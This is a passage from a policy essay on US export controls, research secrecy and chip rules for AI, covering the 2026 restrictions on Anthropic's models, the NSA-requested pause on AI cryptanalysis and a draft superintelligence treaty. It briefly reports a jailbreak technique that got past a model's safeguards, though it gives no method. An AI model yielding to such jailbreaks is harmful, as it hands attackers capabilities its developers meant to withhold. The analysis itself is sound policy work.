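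Officials gave a different account. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the technical assessment to another Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

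The two accounts partly address different questions. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They do not show that Fable's other safeguards would hold, and an official could reasonably treat one failure as a warning. But Kessler's testimony included no test results that outsiders could use to judge that wider risk. Both accounts are also harder to accept entirely at face value because the two sides had been in open conflict since earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

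In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the worrying capability was unique to these models or also present in others that remained in public use. They also asked what criteria the department had used and what would persuade it to lift the order. The first question matters because, if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, withholding Fable would not have kept that capability from a Chinese intelligence officer.

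### Whether answering a question is an export

The dispute also depended on whether Anthropic had exported anything, since its customers received answers but not weights. BIS's earlier advisory opinions on cloud software implied that it had not. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as its release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

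The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a customer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The customer never sees the weights but may end up with much of the model's ability. Anthropic itself had warned that foreign laboratories were doing this.

*Harvard Law Review* argues that the possibility of distillation should not make every model answer a controlled release. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rule but less persuasive as policy, since distillation may be much easier to carry out on a large scale.

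The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised another possibility, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a listed item. An answer reaches the user, so there would be no dispute about whether Anthropic had released it. Controlling answers would also separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones much better than a ban on the model. Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory, however. It restricted the models without identifying any listed item they might help to develop. A supplier would also struggle to apply for a licence for an answer that did not exist yet.

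Anthropic might have argued that Fable was exempt because it was available to the public. *Harvard Law Review* calls this argument plausible, but it looks weaker than the others. The exemption is for material that people can obtain and pass on, and the public could use Fable without obtaining a copy.

Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, though legislators sometimes write down a power an agency already has.

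No court ruled on the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

### Withdrawal, with a right to return

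The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

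Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding. A classifier strict enough to stop nearly every suspicious request to find flaws will also stop some programmers who want to repair their own code, and officials drafting a control face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

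The withdrawal was conditional. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane had a client on the other side of the case, but it quotes the letter directly on this point.

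Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it, a threat that makes the arrangement only partly voluntary.

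Some senators would prefer a power to block unsafe models that is written into law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to include this power and impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic had said during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair, transparent and set out in statute.

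Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish them in the temporary category that once held the satellite-image software. Other developers would then know whether the controls applied to their models. BIS would also have to choose features that a rival model could not easily do without.

### Narrow and broad wording

Adding technical conditions to a control does not necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose foreign customers buy 10,000 planning programs a year, and 100 of these go to armies that the government wants to stop from buying them. A rule covers programs that have all four of a set of features. Each feature is found in half of all programs, independently of the other features and of what the program is for.

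This rule covers one program in 16, or about 6 of the 100 military programs and 619 of the 9,900 civilian ones. If officials drop two of the features, the rule misses fewer armies but burdens more companies, because it covers 25 military programs and 2,475 civilian ones. In both versions, only 1 per cent of the programs covered are military, which is no more accurate than choosing programs at random.

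A feature helps a rule single out military programs only if they have it more often than civilian ones. Suppose 80 of 100 military programs, but only 198 of 9,900 civilian ones, contain data on how much fuel armoured vehicles burn in combat. Of the 278 programs covered by a rule based on that feature alone, 29 per cent would be military, compared with 1 per cent of all the programs. The rule may become less effective over time, because an army with its own fuel records can buy the program without the data and add them after delivery, as ChatBIT's developers did with military dialogue.

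The controls on satellite-image software were worded so narrowly that a supplier could avoid them by changing one feature. A licence requirement for all unpublished reinforcement learning would have been too broad, covering warehouse robots as well as air combat. The letter to Anthropic had both weaknesses. Other companies' models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale, while everyone who relied on Fable, including customers in the United States, lost access to it for 18 days.

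## Restricting research and publication

The letter to Anthropic restricted two finished models. A government that wants to withhold a general method has to act much earlier, because most export controls stop applying to an algorithm once its inventors publish it. The government can intervene when a researcher applies for funding, files a patent application or submits a paper, or it can ban the research. Acting earlier prevents more copies, but officials know less about what the result will be useful for.

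| Instrument | Who decides | When | What they can know about later uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification at source | The agency that pays for the work | Before the work starts | The stated purpose, but no result |
| Funding condition | The funder | When it awards the grant | The proposal, and who else is paying |
| Secrecy order on a patent | The patent office, on a defence agency's advice | After the invention, before the patent | The whole invention and the uses its inventor suggests |
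| Review before publication | An agency, a company or a journal | After the result, before its release | The whole result and its obvious uses |
| Voluntary restraint | The researchers | At any stage | A great deal about the method, little about what armies need |
| Criminal prohibition | Legislators, then prosecutors and courts | Before anyone does the work | Only broad categories of research |

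The strictest American classification rule concerns nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The constitutionality of this "born secret" rule is unsettled. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The rule is limited to atomic weapons and the material that goes into them, whereas a similar rule for planning methods would have to cover ways of making good decisions in general.

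Officials issue secrecy orders later, once they can read a description of the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid an inventor from disclosing, publishing or using an invention. Over the decades, officials have placed hundreds of these orders on patent applications related to cryptography.

Few optimisation methods reach the patent office, and a secrecy order on one that does may come after the method is already public. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T's Bell Laboratories published a method for linear programs that moves through the inside of the region of possible plans, whereas the simplex method follows its edges. AT&T applied for a patent in 1985 and later sold the method, packaged with its own computer, to the Air Force for planning airlifts. An official who read the application would have seen the whole algorithm and could have guessed its military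 value, but readers of Karmarkar's article could have done the same a year earlier.

### What wartime secrecy orders did

The best evidence on secrecy orders comes from the Second World War. The US patent office issued about 11,000 of them, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross compared changes in firms' patenting in the technical classes where they had received orders with changes elsewhere. He also examined the extent to which later inventors built on the secret inventions.

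Gross found that the secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But firms shifted their patenting away from the affected classes until at least 1960, about fifteen years after most of the orders had ended. Secrecy also held back commercial use and follow-on inventions.

Officials did not choose these inventions at random, so some of the shift may have come from falling military demand for things like radar. Gross's result also probably overstates how well secrecy would work for planning methods. An enemy who learned how a radar worked still had to build factories to make it, and wartime inventors had few ways to reach foreign readers. Planning methods can be used without building a factory, and a dozen other groups may be working on the same one. Secrecy could easily harm civilian users as much as it did during the war.

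### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Cryptography is the closest precedent for restricting mathematics. Until the 1970s it belonged almost entirely to governments, and in the United States to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When university researchers began to publish their own ciphers, officials tried several of the instruments in the table within a few years.

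In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after his university protested. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, that it would leave part of his grant for the NSA to fund. Adleman objected because he feared that funding his work would let the agency control what he could publish.

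The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The NSA was an unusually well-informed reviewer because it had the full paper and knew which ciphers governments used, which no journal editor could know. But its review scheme did not bind foreigners or Americans who chose not to take part, and a single leak could defeat it. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

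Secrecy lasted much longer when very few people were looking for the same thing. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government already knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish it until around 1990, about fifteen years later. In the early 1970s, researchers at Britain's GCHQ secretly discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. American academics published the same ideas only a few years later, in 1976 and 1977.

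### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 the Reagan administration was worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a great deal of technology was leaking but that open research accounted for little of it. The panel wanted most university research to stay unrestricted. For a small grey area between open and classified work, it proposed limited controls only where all of the following held:

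- The field is moving fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or other friendly sources protect it equally well.

Bertsimas and Paskov's method for assigning weapons to targets is a good test case for these conditions. It moved quickly from theory to use, with another team running it by the following year. It also has a direct military use, and an army with the right radars and launchers might benefit soon. But it fails the last condition, because column generation has been in textbooks for decades and anyone can download the solvers. Most general-purpose methods would fail that condition too.

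In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the source of the exclusion for fundamental research in today's export rules. It directed that the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government classify the work where national security required control. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding the money, so researchers knew the rules before they started and avoided the kind of surprise Davida had in 1978. But officials had to judge from a proposal, when they knew least about where a general method might lead.

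### Source code as speech

American export rules restricted ciphers but generally not hash functions, which reduce a text of any length to a short fingerprint. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle, which showed that a little extra code could turn a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish his code, and he sued in 1995.

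A district judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for his course, won a narrower ruling in 2000. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

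These cases would help a researcher who wanted to publish a route planner in the United States, because the government would have to justify a licence requirement in court. But their protection is limited. Neither produced a final ruling that the government may never restrict code, and both concerned people who wanted to publish, whereas a company that agrees not to publish has no reason to sue.

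### The pause of 2026

AI companies recently faced that choice. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

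Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with the agency.

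It is uncertain how fully the companies complied. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said all three had paused. Both said Google paused in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had stopped.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the official post-quantum standards, new schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. The statement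 did not mention a pause.

The NSA may want more than a pause, as Reuters' sources said it was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, first access to significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Private employees doing secret government work commonly have clearances, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work because it had been classified.

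OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions, and called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and thought that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

### Keeping a result secret and not looking for one

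The case for withholding these results is strong because the vulnerable systems can be fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Suppose that takes seven months, and that a rival would find the same weakness unaided in three. Publishing immediately would expose the systems for up to seven months, and secrecy would cut this to four. If the rival needed a year, the move would be finished before the rival found the weakness. However, many other organisations will move more slowly, and a spy agency that has recorded encrypted messages can still decrypt them after the systems have been moved.

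The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust ciphers because experts have tried hard to break them in public, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement cites her argument with approval and adds that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

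The timing also supports her argument, because engineers are still choosing and installing the replacements for older ciphers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that this is the best time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, unless it undermines every hard problem that cryptographers rely on. A weakness found now costs far less to repair than one found after banks and phone makers have installed a new standard.

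A pause has one advantage over secrecy, because nobody can steal a result that does not exist yet. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, since the companies provide their own security. But one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause erased most of the American lead. Goldwasser's position seems stronger unless the companies' security is very poor, because defenders will not know to replace a weak cipher unless someone tells them about it.

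### Why ciphers are easier to single out than schedules

An official restricting attacks on ciphers can list what to protect, because HAWK, AES and every cipher in wide use have names and published specifications. There is also a clear test of success, since anybody can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys, as the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. Few civilian businesses need to break ciphers, apart from those that test them.

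A better scheduling method might make a military airlift 4 per cent cheaper or two hours faster, and a parcel company would want the same improvement. The method does not defeat any particular system, and there is no remedy to wait for before publishing it. An official who withheld it would therefore have no natural date on which to release it.

Even in cryptography, the line is harder to draw than this suggests. According to the same post, a subtler result, such as the speed-up against AES, is much harder to check than a full attack. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states what everybody thinks it does. A more serious problem is that the tools for breaking ciphers can come from any area of mathematics, including optimisation.

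In 1978 Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on a packing problem. The public key is a list of weights, for example 24, 7, 26 and 23. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds up the first, third and fourth weights and transmits the total, 73. An eavesdropper has to solve:

$$24x_1+7x_2+26x_3+23x_4=73, \quad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

This is an integer program with a single constraint. It is easy to solve with four weights but looked hopeless with a hundred. The receiver knows a secret method, multiplying by 17 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 29, which turns 73 into 23 and the weights into 2, 3, 7 and 14. Each of these weights is larger than the sum of those before it, so the receiver can recover the message by repeatedly subtracting the largest weight that fits (14, then 7, then 2).

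Adi Shamir broke the basic version of the cipher in 1982 by working out such a shortcut from the public weights alone. His main tool was a new algorithm by Hendrik Lenstra that solves integer programs quickly when they have only a few variables. Lenstra's paper was about integer programming and appeared in an operations research journal. A reviewer screening papers for attacks on ciphers would have had no reason to stop it. Screening cautious enough to stop it would also have stopped much of the civilian research on integer programming.

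### A treaty against AI research

Some researchers want to restrict AI research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent anyone from building it for civilian or military use. The treaty would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$.

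The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because better methods would undo the limits on training. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations to train today would take $10^{22}$ a little over four years from now, and its developers could train it without anyone's approval.

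The treaty would therefore restrict improvements in training methods that greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or cut the computing it needs. It would also restrict ways of training AI outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Each country would set its own penalties, which the drafters expect may need to be severe. They suggest in a footnote that governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

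### Whether a ban could spare civilian optimisation

On paper, the treaty permits research on specific applications, including industrial automation and robots built for particular tasks, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities. Civilian planners could therefore legally develop a better way to route parcels.

The same wording would also exempt research into a better way to assign missiles to targets. The exemption depends on how narrow the research is, and military planning tools are often narrower than civilian ones. Red Force Response, the British planning tool, trained for about sixteen hours on one graphics processor. Even if that processor had been an H100, training would have used roughly $6\times10^{19}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which developers would need approval. A language model that plans deliveries, books hotels and writes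 software could fall under the ban even if no soldier used it. The treaty would therefore do very little to address concerns about arming rivals, and its drafters do not claim that it would.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for the exemption. PPO, the training algorithm behind Red Force Response and the Delft racing drone, has also been used to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Suppose a university team finds a version of PPO that learns from a third as many attempts, and tests it only on warehouse robots. The team has done research on industrial automation, but it may also have found a way to improve general-purpose AI with much less computation. Neither the team nor an inspector would know whether it had until somebody tried the method on a large language model, and the treaty might forbid that experiment.

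The drafters also want to be able to extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI if research on them seems likely to lead to superintelligence. They mention "fast genetic algorithms", which planners use for scheduling, and "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI). GOFAI is an informal name for systems that use explicit rules and symbols, and it includes much of the classic work on search and planning.

Governments could protect most of this work with a clearer exemption for any method that takes an objective and constraints and returns a decision without training a model. Shortest-path algorithms, column generation and ordinary solvers would qualify, and an inspector could confirm this by reading the code. The exemption would not help reinforcement learning. Training a neural network is also an optimisation problem, so the exemption would need an exception for research on solving very large problems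 of that kind faster. Such research may make AI cheaper to train, whether or not the researchers intend it.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher, one of the four drafters, later catalogued 28 ways to verify limits on AI research but deliberately did not specify what the limits should cover. Some are ordinary police and intelligence work, such as search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. Others apply to organisations that declare themselves, and include resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and AI systems that read all of a laboratory's code and report only apparent violations.

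Two of the measures would require researchers to register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. The cryptography scheme of 1981 was similar but voluntary. Scher admits that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict, which limits what registration can achieve. He expects it mainly to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse.

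He has more confidence in inspecting large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a method using too few chips for anyone to detect, but it would then want to use the method on a big cluster, where inspectors could spot it. These inspections would hardly affect civilian planners, because their programs mostly run on ordinary computers, and would miss a military planning tool for the same reason.

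Automated code review would reach many more people, and even accurate software would raise many false alarms. Suppose the software screens 100,000 optimisation projects, of which 100 contain restricted research. If it catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, it will flag 95 restricted projects and 1,998 unrestricted ones. Human inspectors would then have to read about 2,100 projects. The software could only reach that accuracy if somebody had first defined restricted research precisely.

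Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Some people in neighbouring fields, such as scheduling, would probably leave as well, since they would have little to gain from work close enough to the banned research to risk prison. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

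### Civil clauses and civilian money

European governments and universities have tried to keep research civilian by controlling its purpose and its funding. Many German universities have adopted civil clauses that commit them to research for peaceful ends. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds only research focused on civil applications, and a separate European Defence Fund pays for military work.

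These rules can effectively control which projects a university accepts. A civil clause may require a professor to turn down a contract to improve a missile's guidance, but it does not stop an army from reading what the professor publishes. The European Space Agency's founding convention commits it to exclusively peaceful purposes, yet the agency's own research led to the AI that flew the Delft racing drone, and that AI could also be useful to armies.

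Support for separating civilian and military research is weakening. According to a study summarised by Altiorem, an online research library, governments are funding more "dual-use by design" research as they rearm, partly because of lessons from Ukraine. In such research, scientists consider civilian and military applications from the start. An EU regulation of December 2025 removed barriers to investment in dual-use start-ups under one of the EU's innovation schemes, and its proposed research programme for 2028 to 2034 would support dual-use work more broadly. A Bavarian court ruled in March 2026 that the state could prohibit civil clauses, and some research organisations have begun to reconsider theirs.

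The new funding may also bring new restrictions for researchers. The international exemption for basic scientific research covers only work without a specific practical aim. According to Altiorem, even projects at the two earliest stages of technological readiness may now take military uses into account, which makes the exemption harder to interpret. A mathematician who adds a paragraph about military logistics to a grant application to please the funder might lead an export official to question an algorithm that would otherwise have attracted no scrutiny.

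Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and fear that every civilian advance therefore gives governments a reason to control research. They note that controls on AI chips already exist, and expect controls on software and algorithms to follow. They also describe how a university laboratory that accepts defence money may drift away from open research even without a ban. They propose regulating AI weapons according to how the weapons behave, with AI researchers helping to write the rules.

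Good rules for weapons would give governments one less reason to interfere with research. But they would not have prevented the NSA's request to the AI companies, which concerned mathematics that could break encryption, not how weapons select targets.

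## Restricting users, uses and computing power instead of methods

Officials cannot tell from a shortest-path algorithm what it will be used for, but they may be able to tell from who is buying it. Governments can therefore restrict who buys software built on such methods, or restrict the chips that large AI models need, without restricting the methods themselves. Suppliers can also refuse customers or forbid certain uses in their contracts.

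### Checking the buyer

End-use and end-user controls require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. The exporter makes the first check, since licensing officials normally see only the sales for which somebody applies. These rules are the most likely to affect planning software:

| Rule | Whom or what it covers | Which items need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| US military end-use rule | Armed forces, national police and those who support them, in China, Russia and several other countries | For Russia, everything under the EAR; for China, only items on a special list |
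| US military-intelligence rule | Intelligence branches of the armed forces in a similar group of countries | Everything under the EAR |
| US Entity List | Companies, institutes and people whom officials have named | Usually everything under the EAR |
| EU catch-all | Buyers in countries under an arms embargo who want an item for making or equipping weapons | Any unlisted dual-use item |

These rules can single out armies much better than a technical description can. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 buyers, a rule based on four arbitrary features caught only about 6 of the 100 armies. An end-user rule could cover all 100 and hardly any parcel companies. If 40 of the armies bought through front companies, the rule would still stop the other 60.

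A rule covering everything under the EAR still leaves out published software, so any army can download HiGHS, a free solver. The special list for China also leaves out EAR99 items, so under the rule as it stood in July 2024, a supplier could have sold an EAR99 route planner to a Chinese army transport office without a licence if the office was not on the Entity List or part of military intelligence. That month, BIS proposed extending the rule to everything under the EAR.

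The European catch-all covers items that a buyer wants to build into listed military equipment or use to make such equipment. That link to equipment matters more than whether the buyer is an army. Fuel-planning software on an office laptop is probably not covered, though the same software inside an artillery command system might be. In 2003 the Wassenaar states agreed on a similar clause for cases where officials tell the exporter about the military use.

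SIPRI suggests extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users. It also points out that treaties give officials clear grounds for refusing exports that would help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but governments have not agreed which military uses of AI deserve the same treatment, a problem that better drafting would not solve.

### What the exporter has to know

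Most of these rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the military use or user. Under the EAR, this includes being aware that such a use or user is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the exporter ignored known facts or deliberately avoided finding out.

A trading company with two employees and no vehicles might order software to schedule 4,000 fuel trucks. BIS guidance treats a mismatch between a product and the buyer's business as a red flag, so the supplier has to ask questions before shipping. The buyer may say it is acting for an oil company and produce a convincing contract. The supplier has then probably done all that the law requires, even if the buyer is really acting for an army. Punishing exporters regardless of what they knew would close this gap, but many would then refuse small foreign customers they could not afford to investigate.

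Other customers work with the military openly. In 2017 the logistics branch of China's air force signed cooperation agreements with five delivery and logistics companies, including SF Express and JD Logistics. A solver that such a company buys to route parcels will route military supplies equally well. The American definition of a military end user includes companies whose work is meant to support military end uses. That clearly covers a firm that repairs tanks, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that delivers boots to a barracks alongside civilian parcels. An official could refuse the licence and hurt a mostly civilian business, or grant it on condition that the company doesn't use the software for military deliveries, which would be hard to check.

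The Entity List avoids some of these judgements because the exporter only has to look for a name. But officials have to add each name, and a front company can change its name within weeks. BIS added 143 entities during 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

In September 2025 BIS tried to cover subsidiaries as well, through an Affiliates Rule that extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together owned 50 per cent or more. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out that the rule depended on ownership, not control. It would have covered a joint venture in which two listed firms held 30 and 25 per cent, but not one in which a single listed firm held 49 per cent and chose every director.

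The rule lasted six weeks. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal in which China suspended its own new export controls on rare earths. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) explained in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted, and advised companies to use the year to find out who owned their customers.

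Governments also inspect some buyers after a sale. This works for a machine tool, because an inspector can check whether it is still in the factory. But an inspector who finds planning software running in a parcel company's office cannot tell whether someone has also copied it onto an army laptop.

### Why chips are easier to withhold

Chips are easier to restrict than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Each chip can be in only one place, does one job at a time and needs electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so officials can restrict supply and count the chips at the factory.

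Chips were also a good guide to which companies were building the most capable models. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, more computing power and data have reliably produced better models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators could therefore watch a handful of large companies by tracking scarce chips and energy, and leave everyone else alone.

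American controls rank a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China. These include the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment. The rule also requires buyers to screen the people who use the chips remotely, and applicants to list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

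### The rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia, because BIS did not count remote computing as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes how the November 2026 rule narrows that position without abandoning it. The rule controls the shipment of chips to the data centre but not the rental itself.

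An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. This also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP added up across the chips. With H100s, the limit is:

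$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990\times 16}\approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

With the newer B200, it is about 330.

The owner or operator of a data centre also needs the licence if the centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner or operator who had no part in the original purchase. Centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case, and expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

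The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.

Officials may have had in mind the recent case of Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore that they suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have ended up in China.

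The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The case for consistency is strong, because a company can train as good a model on rented chips as on chips it owns. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said it would help protect America's lead in AI.

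The threshold still allows serious work. If 758 H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about $2.6\times10^{22}$ operations a day. They would take more than ten years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, where the old American control on model weights began, but only about 39 days to reach $10^{24}$, above which the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training. The same cluster could also have supplied the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, although DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

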